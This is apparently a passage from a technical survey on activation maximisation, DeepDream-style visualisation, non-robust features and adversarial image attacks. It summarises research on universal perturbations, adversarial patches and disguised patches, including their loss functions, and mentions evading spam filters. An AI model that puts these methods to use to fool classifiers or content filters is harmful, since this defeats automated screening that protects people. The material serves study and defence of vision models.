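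In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, in this way on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Training used an L2 limit of 3, or about 2 grey levels per pixel value. To generate pictures, they raised the probability of one class for 60 steps with a limit of 40. They used no roughness penalty or octaves, yet the results were recognisable objects. The network was only 45% accurate as a classifier.

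Their starting images helped a little, because each was a random blur with the typical colours and layout of the target class, which is a mild prior. But they also started from photographs of one class and turned them into another, such as horses into zebras, and Kaur and colleagues did the same with randomly chosen photographs and target classes.

Such pictures are hard to score by machine. On ImageNet, the pictures made by Santurkar and colleagues got an Inception Score of 259, against 233 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator. This score rewards pictures that another classifier labels confidently. They did much worse on a second measure, which compares the pictures' statistics with those of real photographs (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). The researchers point out that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often transfer to other networks. The other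 classifier's confidence may therefore be partly the result of a successful attack.

Adversarial training isn't the only method that works. Kaur and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of a picture:

f̂(x) = average of f(x + n), where n is random noise with standard deviation σ

Kaur and colleagues ran the ascent with the same limit of 40 on an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one and a smoothed one. The ordinary network gave the grainy photographs described above, while the other two gave pictures that resembled the target class. On the smoothed network, the ascent tended to produce one whole object with σ at 1.0 and scattered features of the class over the picture with σ at 0.25. This comparison is the clearest evidence that the classifier can take the place of an image prior, though it too was judged by eye. Kaur and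 colleagues call the property perceptually aligned gradients, meaning that following the gradient produces something a person would recognise as the class.

Training against tiny changes may have this effect on large ones because it removes noise from the gradient, as Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*. Such noise makes a network easier to attack without making it more accurate. The weighted sum shows how this could work. Suppose that in every training picture each 10-by-10 block has uniform brightness. Then only the total weight of a block affects the score, and the 100 weights inside it can take any values with that total. Replacing each weight with its block's average, typically about 0.0008 in size, leaves the score of every training picture the same. But changing the pixels separately by one grey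 level can now change the score by at most 0.03 instead of 0.39, and the most effective such change is uniform within each block, even without a prior. To change the score as much as before, an attacker needs a change 12.6 times larger.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give a more general version. They treat realistic images as a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. Any small change to an image then has a part that runs along the surface and a part that leaves it. They prove that, for very small random changes, the share of the network's response that comes from leaving the surface equals the share of its gradient's squared length that points off the surface. A network that ignores changes leading off the surface therefore has a gradient that runs along it, towards other realistic images.

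The proof doesn't explain why robust training should produce such a network, since this training penalises sensitivity equally in every direction. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the labels are responsible, because telling the classes apart requires sensitivity along the surface but not off it. They support this with experiments on several kinds of robust training, but treat it as a hypothesis.

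Plain ascent from noise gives recognisable images only when the network is quite robust. Among the 18 networks of Salvatore and colleagues, one resisted attacks of up to 8 grey levels on 43% of test pictures, but its samples looked like noise for every class. Another resisted them on 71% and gave a recognisable horse, dog and deer, but not all ten classes were recognisable. These results look less favourable than those of Santurkar and colleagues in 2019. The stopping rule probably explains part of the gap, because Salvatore and colleagues stopped at 90% probability, while Santurkar and colleagues ran all 60 steps from a start that already had the right colours.

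Researchers still choose robust classifiers for their gradients. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses one to steer an image generator towards a class, citing Srinivas and Fleuret's 2021 finding that an ordinary classifier's gradients can be changed arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. For the same reason, *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks to find realistic paths from one picture to another.

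### Attacks that use activation maximisation

Activation maximisation can also produce adversarial patterns. Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, wanted a universal perturbation but assumed that the attacker had no photographs to make it from. Their program feeds the pattern δ to the network by itself and minimises

−log( l₁(δ) · l₂(δ) · … · l_K(δ) ), with no entry of δ larger than 10 grey levels

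where lᵢ is the average activation in layer i. This raises the activations in all the convolutional layers together. The product requires every layer to respond, because a single value near zero would ruin it. The idea is that strong but meaningless activations drown out those of whatever photograph the attacker adds the pattern to.

DeepDream does something very similar, but to a single layer. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) describes a later version of the attack that is even closer to DeepDream. It raises the L2 norm of each layer's activations, which is the objective given in the DeepDream notebook. *Fast Feature Fool* and DeepDream also both used GoogLeNet. Yet the attack produces a faint pattern that people don't notice on a photograph, while DeepDream produces animals. The attack can change each pixel by at most 10 grey levels, and it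 doesn't use DeepDream's octaves or random shifts.

The pattern for GoogLeNet changed the label of 56% of 50,000 photographs. On four other networks the rate ranged from 44% to 82%, and patterns made for one network and tried on another averaged 41%. The attack did use some data, because the program tested the pattern on 1,000 photographs to decide which version to keep.

Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018), in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, used activation maximisation to replace the missing photographs. They started from random noise and raised the raw score of one class until its probability reached a randomly chosen level between 55% and 99%. As a prior, they used small random rotations, crops and changes of scale. They called the results class impressions and made ten for each of 1,000 classes. The pictures contain several recognisable patterns from the class, scattered at different angles.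 Mopuri and colleagues considered amplifying an existing picture, as DeepDream does, but started from noise because they wanted substitutes for real examples of each class.

They then trained a second network to produce universal perturbations that would change the labels of these 10,000 impressions, and tested the perturbations on real photographs. The perturbations were again limited to 10 grey levels. The table gives the percentage of labels changed on five of their six networks. Its last column gives the results for the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which needs real photographs.

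| Network | Random noise | *Fast Feature Fool* | Class impressions | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 13 | 82 | 92 | 94 |
| CaffeNet | 13 | 81 | 89 | 93 |
| GoogLeNet | 10 | 56 | 75 | 79 |
| VGG-16 | 9 | 47 | 72 | 78 |
| ResNet-152 | 9 | 30 | 61 | 84 |

On most of the networks, the impressions did nearly as well as photographs. An image made by ascent can therefore contain much of what a classifier uses to recognise a class, even if no one would mistake it for a photograph. But the impressions were used only to train the network that makes the perturbations and never appear in the finished attack, so these results don't show what would happen if an attacker laid the impressions over other pictures.

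### Shapes in averaged perturbations

If speckle comes mainly from the peculiarities of one network, averaging over many networks should cancel it and leave what the networks share. Menn and colleagues tried this with 270 networks and 200 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. For each photograph, they made ten copies, each with slightly different noise, attacked every copy on every network, and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations.

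In untargeted attacks, the averaged perturbation showed the outline of the object in the original photograph, with light and dark reversed. Adding it to the photograph reduces the contrast of the features that identify the object. Menn and colleagues scaled up each averaged perturbation to make it visible and asked people to match it to one of the 20 classes. For one common attack, 80.7% of the answers named the class of the original photograph, compared with the 5% expected from guessing.

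They didn't test people on perturbations from a single network, but they tested VGG-16, a classifier that had played no part in making the perturbations, on both these and the averaged ones. VGG-16 named the right class for 56% of the averaged perturbations but only 5.5% of those from a single network, which is close to guessing. So the shapes exist in adversarial perturbations, but in any one from a single network they are too weak or incomplete for VGG-16 to recognise.

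The shapes also account for much of the perturbations' effect on accuracy. Four test networks labelled 81.8% of the original photographs correctly. Menn and colleagues then changed every pixel by about 5 grey levels, using only the sign of the perturbation to set the direction. Accuracy fell to 63.3% with perturbations from a single network and to 13.2% with the averaged ones. When they applied the averaged perturbation only inside the outline of the object, accuracy was between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack. When they applied it only to the background, which covered a larger area, accuracy was between 61% and 69%.

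Targeted attacks had a different, weaker effect, in which features of the target class appeared. When the target for a picture of a hen was "cock", the averaged attack made the hen's comb larger and redder. A Siamese cat with the target "tiger" gained orange fur and clearer stripes. The animals in each pair are similar, and most networks respond to the same few changes. For very different classes, such as a car and a snake, each network's perturbation changed the image in a different way, so the features tended to cancel out in the average.

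## What "natural features" can mean, and whether dreamed images contain them

Anyone would call a large red comb a natural feature of a cock. Few people would say that of the faint speckle produced by attacking a single network, yet the speckle can raise the "cock" score too. Whether dreamed images contain a class's natural features therefore depends on what the phrase means. It has three common meanings:

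- **Photo-like features** are statistics that ordinary photographs share whatever they show, such as the 1/f² spectrum.
- **Predictive features** are patterns that go together with a class label in real data, whether or not people can see them.
- **Used features** are patterns that a particular network responds to when it processes ordinary pictures of the class.

A picture can have one kind of natural feature without the others. A picture of random clouds can be photo-like and contain nothing that predicts "cat". An outline drawing of a cat has ears and whiskers, which predict "cat", but lacks the statistics of a photograph. If an adversarially trained network ignores a faint texture that predicts "cat", a picture with only that texture has a predictive feature that the network doesn't use.

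### The argument behind the technique

Treating dreamed images as a source of class features relies on an argument like this:

1. Gradient ascent raises the activation of the class's output neuron.
2. On ordinary pictures, that activation rises with the features of the class.
3. The same link holds for the pictures that ascent produces.
4. So a dreamed image contains more of the class's natural features than the picture it started from.

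The argument applies to dreaming that targets an output neuron, such as the non-spam neuron in Phung and Stamp's study. The released DeepDream code amplifies a middle layer instead of a class score, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

Step 1 is easy to check, because the program can print the activation as it runs. The increase can be very large. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied ascent to a model that predicts brain activity. For the optimised picture, the model predicted about four times as much activity in the brain's face area as for a portrait photograph. According to the paper, this doesn't mean the model treats the picture as a face in any everyday sense.

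A higher score for a class doesn't guarantee that the network chooses that class, though. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) tested two established visualisation methods on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Although both methods raise the class score directly, ResNet-50 gave the intended label to only 21% of the pictures from one method and 29% from the other. It labelled a picture made for "Maltese dog" as "silky terrier", with "coral reef" in second place. This may be partly because both methods run the ascent on random crops, whereas the network had to label the whole picture. Even so, it is worth checking that a dreamed image gets the intended label.

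Step 2 is about as reliable as the classifier. Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet, labels 69% of ImageNet test photographs correctly with its first guess, so its output neurons clearly respond to something that correlates with the classes. We can't tell from high accuracy whether people can see what the neurons respond to.

### Predictive features that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. They scale f so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if, for some ρ > 0,

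average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ

This means that f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A feature is robustly useful if it still predicts the class after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every picture. That is, for some γ > 0,

average of [ minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful feature that fails this requirement for every γ ≥ 0 is a non-robust feature.

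Suppose one feature measures ear shape, another measures a faint texture, and both have an average y · f(x) of 0.4. If the attacker can shift the ear measurement by at most 0.1, its worst-case average is 0.3, so it is robust. If the attacker can shift the texture measurement by 1, its worst-case average is −0.6, so the texture predicts the wrong class on attacked pictures. On ordinary pictures both features predict the class equally well, so ordinary training rewards them equally.

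To find out whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures that appear to have the wrong labels. They took a photograph of, say, a dog, used a small targeted attack to make an ordinary network classify it as a cat, and labelled the altered photograph "cat". To a person it still looks like a dog. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

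| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on a nine-class ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered photographs, new labels chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered photographs, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row is the most convincing. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns from the visible dogs will call real dogs cats, and its accuracy will fall below the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. The network got 43.7%, so it must have learned from the small changes the attack made. These changes evidently contain patterns that also occur in real cat photographs and help to identify them.

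Some adversarial speckle therefore consists of natural features in the predictive sense. A dreamed image can also contain predictive features of its class without looking like anything in particular. Mopuri and colleagues used class impressions, which are made by ascent, in place of photographs to train an attack. This is evidence that images made by ascent do contain such features.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a pattern can be useful for classification without being a real feature. For example, if an attacker adds the same meaningless mark to every training picture of a cat, that mark predicts "cat". Li and colleagues propose that a real feature should also be useful in other kinds of learning. They tried three that don't use labels: recognising two altered copies of the same picture (contrastive learning), filling in hidden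 patches, and removing noise (diffusion). For each, they trained a network on pictures containing only robust or only non-robust features, then trained a simple classifier on what the network had learned. They report the classifier's accuracy as a share of the same method's accuracy with ordinary pictures.

On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of the accuracy in every kind of learning, while non-robust features fell to 31% in the worst case. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, non-robust features kept 65% of the accuracy in ordinary training with labels but only 14% in diffusion. Some of this gap is expected, because the non-robust features came from a network trained with labels and so were most likely to suit another such network. These results are a good reason not to call the patterns features of cats in general, but they matter less to someone attacking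 a spam filter, which is itself a classifier trained with labels.

### Adversarial bugs

Some adversarial examples work without adding or removing features that predict a class in real data. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call these "adversarial bugs" in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Each one exploits an irregularity in one particular trained network.

To tell the two apart, they train four more networks of the same design from different random starting weights and average their outputs. Networks trained in this way usually learn similar features from the data but have different irregularities. The measure is

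(change in the average output from the original to the altered picture) / (typical difference in that output between real pictures of the two classes)

The change and the difference are both Jensen–Shannon distances, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A value near 1 means that the other networks also assign the picture to a different class. A value near 0 means that their outputs hardly change, so the attack works only on the network it was made for.

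Crawford and colleagues then compared two sets of adversarial examples made from CIFAR-10 pictures. They made one with an ordinary targeted attack, with a limit of 16 grey levels, and the other with a method designed not to fool the additional networks. They then applied the same kinds of random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that the attacked network had seen in training. Afterwards, 95.1% of the ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label. Only 3.9% of the other set did, and 85.7% went back to their original label.

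The two sets were extremes, and Crawford and colleagues expect real attacks to lie on a continuum between them. They found that attacks making small changes often produced bugs, while those making larger changes mostly used predictive features.

They didn't test dreamed images. DeepDream's large changes and random shifts should both favour predictive features over bugs. But the random shifts also make the label test less informative for a dreamed image, because the ascent has already selected patterns that survive small shifts. Showing the dreamed image to separately trained networks would be a better test.

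### How far the visible and invisible features overlap

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small parts of larger, recognisable patterns rather than unrelated quirks of the data. A cat's whiskers, for example, are thin lines that a small change can remove or fake, but they are also part of a face that people recognise.

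They trained a network on altered photographs with random labels, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, so that it learned mainly non-robust features. They tested it on pictures rebuilt to contain only the features that a robust network uses. If the two kinds of features were unrelated, the network should do no better than guessing, which gives 10% on CIFAR-10. It scored 21% to 23% on the pictures rebuilt with robust networks, while an ordinary classifier scored 56% to 80%. When each class always had the same wrong label in training, the network's score dropped to 11% to 14%.

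There is probably some overlap, but it looks modest. These figures may even overstate it, because Crawford and colleagues found that pictures rebuilt this way still contain non-robust features, which could account for some of the correct answers.

Ilyas and colleagues point out that adding priors to make a visualisation easier to interpret hides features that are predictive for ordinary networks. DeepDream's octaves and random shifts may also hide fine patterns that the classifier learned for the class, so an image with more photo-like features can have fewer predictive ones.

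### Does the link hold for images made by ascent?

The argument depends most on step 3, because that step extends a link observed on ordinary pictures to pictures of a very different kind. Gradient ascent changes a picture in whatever way raises the classifier's response, so it may raise the response without adding the feature that usually produces it, just as holding a match under a wall thermometer raises the reading without warming the room.

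In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built a network in which steps 1 and 2 are true and step 3 is false. They added a unit to Inception-V1, together with a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from pictures made by ascent. The unit copies the activation of the "feather" neuron when the input is a photograph, and that of a doughnut neuron when the input comes from ascent. It therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but visualising it produces a doughnut. The small classifier was right 99.5% of the time, since pictures made by ascent from noise are easy to tell from photographs at every stage. Changing the visualisations of the whole last layer in this way reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

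Their second method needs no such classifier. It uses the fact that visualisations often activate a unit more strongly than any photograph does. They added filters to ResNet-50 that have no effect up to the highest activation seen on natural images and dominate above it. All 512 units in one layer then produced nearly the same visualisation, with no change in accuracy.

These networks were manipulated on purpose. To see whether ordinary networks do something similar by themselves, Geirhos and colleagues compared the paths that pictures take through an unmodified Inception-V1. If a visualisation shows what the network looks for in cat photographs, it should activate roughly the same units as cat photographs do, in the middle layers as well as at the end. For each layer, they measured how well the activations for two pictures correlate, and rescaled the result:

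path similarity = (v − d) / (s − d)

Here s is the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, d is the average for photographs of different classes, and v is the average between a photograph and the visualisation of its class. If s is 0.5, d is 0.3 and v is 0.32, the path similarity is 0.1. A value of 1 means the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph from a different class does.

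Through the first two thirds of the layers, the value was close to 0. In these layers, a visualisation of "cat" had no more in common with cat photographs than a picture of a pizza did. The value rose in the last third, as expected, because the ascent pushes the output neuron at the end of the network as high as it can. The mismatch would not matter much if it were limited to the earliest layers, since a drawing and a photograph of a cat also have different edges and colours, but it continued into layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects.

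The visualisations activated the right neuron mostly through a route that photographs don't take, which is good evidence against step 3 for used features. But they came from only one network, Inception-V1, and from a standard method that starts from noise. The released DeepDream code uses the same network, but a dreamed image starts from an existing picture and may keep some of that picture's route.

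### What the theorem proves

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a visualisation could guarantee in principle. Their theorem considers a function f that gives each picture an activation between 0 and 1. They suppose that a user has a perfect visualisation, which consists of the pictures with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values. They then ask how well the user can predict the activation for another picture.

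Guessing halfway between the highest and lowest values is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no method of prediction can guarantee a smaller error. For any f and any way of using the visualisation, there is another function with the same highest and lowest pictures for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some picture.

This remains true if the user knows that f is a neural network, or even a trained one. A second theorem shows that the user can't be sure whether a new picture's activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value. To have a guarantee, the user must know much more about f, for example that it is constant or that it is a straight-line function of a single input. Knowing a strict enough limit on how fast the activation can change between similar pictures also helps with the second question.

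These worst-case results prove that a misleading function always exists, but not that training tends to produce one. The theorem also does not account for what a person looking at a visualisation already knows about how photographs look and what the network was trained to do. Whether visualisations help in practice has to be measured.

### How well people predict activations

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people can use example pictures to predict what activates a channel of Inception-V1. Each participant saw reference pictures that strongly or weakly activate one channel, then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly. In some trials the reference pictures were synthetic, made by the method of Olah and colleagues, and in others they were photographs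 from ImageNet.

| Reference pictures | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82 |
| Photographs | 92 |
| One synthetic picture | 65 |
| One photograph | 73 |

Guessing would give 50%, and participants who saw no reference pictures did little better. The first two rows come from an experiment with 10 people and the last two from one with 23. Participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than non-experts, and channels chosen for their clear visualisations gave only slightly better results than random ones.

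The 82% is the best evidence for step 3. If synthetic pictures showed nothing that a channel responds to in photographs, people could not have used them to predict its response to new photographs. But the task was fairly easy, because the new photographs came from the two extremes of activation. The study also tested channels inside the network, while Geirhos and colleagues tested output neurons.

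The two findings are compatible, because a synthetic picture can contain a pattern that a channel also detects in photographs and still activate most other units in unusual ways. A participant needs to notice only that pattern.

The comparison slightly favours photographs, because the new pictures were photographs too. Even so, someone who wants to know what a network uses in real pictures should look first at the ones that activate it most. The same applies to a spammer with plenty of non-spam images, because those images already contain the features that dreaming is supposed to extract.

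### Visualisations that stay close to real photographs

One response to these problems is to keep the optimised picture closer to real ones. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* does this by how it builds the picture, while several newer methods use real photographs or an image generator trained on them.

Görgün and colleagues replaced activation maximisation with a method called VITAL. For a class neuron, it adjusts a synthetic picture until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of 50 training photographs of the class. Suppose a channel has activations of 5, 1 and 3 at three positions in the synthetic picture, and its sorted activations for the photographs average 2, 4 and 6. VITAL matches the values by rank, so the targets for 5, 1 and 3 are 6, 2 and 4, and it reduces the squared differences. A stripe repeated over the whole picture would produce too many high activations,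 so the method discourages it unless the photographs have it too.

ResNet-50 gave the intended label to 99.9% of the resulting pictures. CLIP, which wasn't used to make them, recognised 66.6%, close to its 69.1% for real photographs and far above the 7% and 13% for the two older methods. VITAL also got the best ratings in a study with 58 people. However, the main experiments don't include the path check of Geirhos and colleagues. VITAL directly copies the activations of real photographs in the middle layers, so the photographs provide much of the content that ascent would otherwise have to produce. A good score on the path check would therefore mean less for VITAL than for other methods.

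Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that looking for a single best picture is itself the mistake. They want a range of pictures that activate a feature strongly while staying as close as possible to ordinary photographs. If p(x) is the probability of an ordinary picture x and s(x) is the activation, the range with the smallest departure from ordinary pictures for a given average activation is

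q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where a larger β gives more weight to the activation. Consider three pictures with β = 1:

| Picture | p | s | p · exp(s) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common photograph | 0.9 | 1 | 2.45 | 55% |
| Photograph with the feature | 0.1 | 3 | 2.01 | 45% |
| Extreme synthetic pattern | 0.000001 | 8 | 0.003 | 0.07% |

Activation maximisation picks the synthetic pattern because its activation of 8 is the highest. The formula almost never picks that pattern, but makes the photograph with the feature 4.5 times as likely as before.

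The method, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model to represent ordinary pictures. At each denoising step, it changes the picture slightly to raise the activation. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 100 features of the vision network DINOv3 and adjusted the competing methods to reach similar activations. Four people rated how clearly each set of pictures showed one shared idea, on a scale from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for a form of activation maximisation. These experiments measure picture quality and agreement among raters. They don't test whether the network processes the pictures along the same path as natural ones.

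Other methods also rely heavily on an image generator. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion produce pictures that cause a high activation. Zhou and colleagues object that a prompt can express only what words can describe, which works better for named classes than for features inside a network. *Structured Visual Landscape* (2026) moves a picture's compressed description towards an average for pictures with the desired response, then uses a diffusion model to draw the result. For one unit that responds to green plants and insects, this raised the activation more than an earlier method did.

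A generator makes the picture photo-like almost by definition, but it also adds details of its own, and a viewer can't easily tell which details come from the classifier. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite risk, that preferring natural pictures can leave out patterns that are important to the network's output but don't occur in natural-looking images. The non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues are obvious candidates for such patterns.

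### A path check on ascent from a photograph

The method most similar to DeepDream has gone through a path check. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph x₀ and raises a chosen activation s, but with a penalty for moving too far from the original. Leaving out the random crops and noise, which it applies equally to both pictures, it maximises

s(x) − λ · ‖a(x) − a(x₀)‖

where a(x) is the list of activations in an early layer and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Measuring the distance in activations instead of pixels makes a visible difference. A pixel penalty produces faint patterns all over the picture, while the activation penalty concentrates the changes where the photograph already has something relevant.

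With a moderate λ, the resulting pictures' activations correlate with those of real photographs of the class even better than the photographs' activations correlate with each other. The paper calls such pictures "supernatural", but a simple effect of averaging could explain the result. If every photograph's activations consist of a class average plus an individual part with the same variance, two photographs correlate at 0.5, while a picture that matches the class average exactly correlates with each of them at about 0.71. A high correlation may therefore mean that the picture is typical of its class, not that it is more natural than a photograph.

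Without the penalty, the pictures move away from the natural path and towards that of conventional visualisations. With a very strong penalty, the early layers stay natural, but the later ones match the class less well. DeepDream has no such penalty, so the result without it is the closest measurement to a path check on dreamed images. Starting from a photograph is evidently not enough to make step 3 true.

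Pictures that passed the check helped people only slightly. Participants had to predict which of two pictures activates a feature. They were right 58.4% of the time after seeing accentuated pictures, 55.9% after seeing highly activating photographs and 50.3% with no explanation, each with a standard error of about 5 points. The test deliberately used unusual cases, which probably explains why photographs helped much less than in the study by Borowski and colleagues.

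The method can also add features that the photograph lacked. When the program started from a photograph of an iguana and raised the score for "school bus", one of the classes that the photograph suppressed most, the picture changed a great deal. Someone trying to explain the network could wrongly conclude that it had detected something like a bus in the iguana, so the paper recommends showing only the changes in regions that already contributed to the score. An attacker has no reason to hide the other changes, because the attack is meant to add features of a class that the picture doesn't belong to.

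## What it means to disguise an adversarial image

Someone who adds features of another class to a picture may still need to hide them from somebody. Papers on adversarial images call this stealth, camouflage or disguise, often without specifying who is supposed to be fooled. An altered picture can have any of four properties:

- **Imperceptible.** People can't see that the picture has changed, even when they look for changes. To test this, researchers mix altered and unaltered pictures and ask people to tell them apart.
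- **Inconspicuous.** People see the added material but don't suspect anything. The test needs people who don't know that an attack is possible, because a warning would make them suspicious.
- **Disguised.** People see the added material and take it for something other than the class it triggers. The test is to ask them what it shows, without naming the target class.
- **Evasive.** A machine filter lets the picture through. No person has to be deceived, so the test is to run the picture through the filter, ideally one that the attacker couldn't use while making it.

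A change that nobody can see won't arouse suspicion, but otherwise one property doesn't guarantee another. For example, a flower stuck to a stop sign may look like a flower and still seem odd there, and a spam image can get past a filter even with a glaring pattern across it.

### The toaster sticker

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on imperceptibility altogether. Instead of changing a whole photograph slightly, they replaced a small part of it with a patch and let the patch look like anything. The patch they wanted was

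p̂ = arg max over p of the average of log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))

Here ŷ is the target class, and A(p, x, l, t) is the photograph x with the patch p pasted in at location l after a transformation t, such as rotation or scaling. The average covers many photographs, locations and transformations, so a single patch has to work across nearly all of them.

For the target "toaster", the result was a sticker that looks like a psychedelic toaster. VGG-16 classified a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When Brown and colleagues put the printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had made the sticker with full access to five networks, including VGG-16. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in as a control, was much less effective. Their explanation is that a classifier must give one label to a scene with several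 objects, so it learns to detect the most salient one, and the sticker is more salient to the network than any real object.

This sticker is not disguised, since people can see the toaster in it. Brown and colleagues made further versions that had to stay close to a tie-dye pattern, some of them in the shape of a peace sign. They report that these kept much of the patch's power. But in *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, Doan, Xue and colleagues compared the plain and disguised patches on VGG-16 at several sizes and found the disguised one clearly weaker.

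Brown and colleagues didn't test the disguises on people, but they give two reasons why a visible patch could still be dangerous. First, many systems run without a person checking each input, and there the patch only has to be evasive. Second, people who notice the patch may take it for art, which would make it inconspicuous. The second reason is plausible for a tie-dye peace sign, which many people would ignore on a laptop lid, but it remains a guess.

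### A loss function that defines disguise

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, define a disguised attack as one that is "perceptible and resembling something other than the target class". Their main aim was to show people which realistic features cause a network to make mistakes, rather than to fool them. A patch of speckle or a patch that simply shows the target is useless for that purpose.

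They made their patches with the image generator BigGAN by altering its internal activations instead of the pixels. The loss for a patch a, which the program tries to make small, adds several terms to the ordinary attack loss:

λ₁ · TV(a) + λ₂ · L_fake(a) + λ₃ · H(a) − λ₄ · L_target(a)

The λs are weights. TV(a) measures roughness and keeps speckle down. The other three terms spell out what counts as a disguise:

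- **The patch looks real.** L_fake(a) is high when BigGAN's discriminator, a network trained to tell real pictures from generated ones, judges the patch to be generated.
- **It looks like some particular thing.** H(a) is the entropy of another classifier's output for the patch. Entropy is low when one class gets nearly all the probability and high when many classes share it.
- **It doesn't look like the target.** L_target(a) is the loss that classifier would have if the target were the correct label. It is high when the classifier gives the target a low probability, and the minus sign rewards that.

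The last two terms do different work, as an invented example with three classes shows. Suppose the target is "toaster" and both terms have a weight of 1:

| What the patch looks like | Toaster | Crane | Sofa | H | L_target | H − L_target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A toaster | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.00 |
| A crane | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 3.00 | −2.60 |

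The entropy term alone would favour the toaster and the crane equally, so it takes the combined loss to favour the crane over the toaster. The loss doesn't specify which other class the patch should resemble, so the optimisation determines it.

All three terms use a network in place of a human viewer. As with any picture made by gradient ascent, a patch may score well on the networks but not look convincing to a person. Casper and colleagues reduced this risk by using adversarially trained classifiers for the last two terms, which made the patches easier to interpret.

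### How well the disguised patches worked

Casper and colleagues compared seven versions of the method, leaving out the generator, single terms of the loss, or several parts together. The version without any of these parts was essentially Brown and colleagues' method. For each version, they made patches with random target classes until 250 were successfully disguised. They then pasted each patch into 100 photographs, covering a sixteenth of each, and recorded a ResNet-50's average confidence in the target class.

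The baseline was ordinary photographs of the target class, shrunk to the same size and pasted in. The average confidence in the target was 0.0024, so a small natural picture of the target is almost useless as an attack at this size, and a successful patch must contain something more than a good likeness. The results for the patches varied widely with the target class. The method of Brown and colleagues was the least effective of the seven and had the third-lowest rate of successful disguise. Among some of the other versions, stronger attacks were less well disguised, and the weights in the loss control this tradeoff.

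The physical test was harder. They printed the ten best of another 100 patches and photographed each beside nine everyday objects, such as a lemon and a backpack. The average confidence in the target was 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so some printed patches worked well and others hardly at all.

In this comparison, a patch counted as "successfully disguised" if the attacked network, shown the patch by itself, didn't give it the target label. No person took part in this test. The researchers measured realism by the confidence of another network, Inception-v3, in whatever label it gave the patch. They also looked at the patches and judged those made with the full loss to be the best disguised.

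Casper and colleagues admit that some disguises fail. One patch with the target "pufferfish" clearly shows a crane, and the network also classifies it as a crane when given the patch as a full-size picture. Yet the crane has the colouring and markings of a pufferfish. When the patch is shrunk and pasted into a photograph, the fine details that make it a crane may fade while the pufferfish markings remain. The researchers concede that the more a patch resembles its target, the less disguised it is, and arguably the less adversarial.

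They add that someone who knows the target will find traces of it far more easily than someone who doesn't. This is a fair defence of the crane, but the same effect applies to the researchers, who knew every target when they judged the patches. A proper test would show each patch, at the size used in the attack, to people who know nothing about it.

### Borrowing a style, an object or a texture

Other researchers start from something that people already accept as ordinary. Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, borrow the style of a second picture, such as the rust and stains on an old sign. Their loss is

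(style + content + smoothness) + λ · attack

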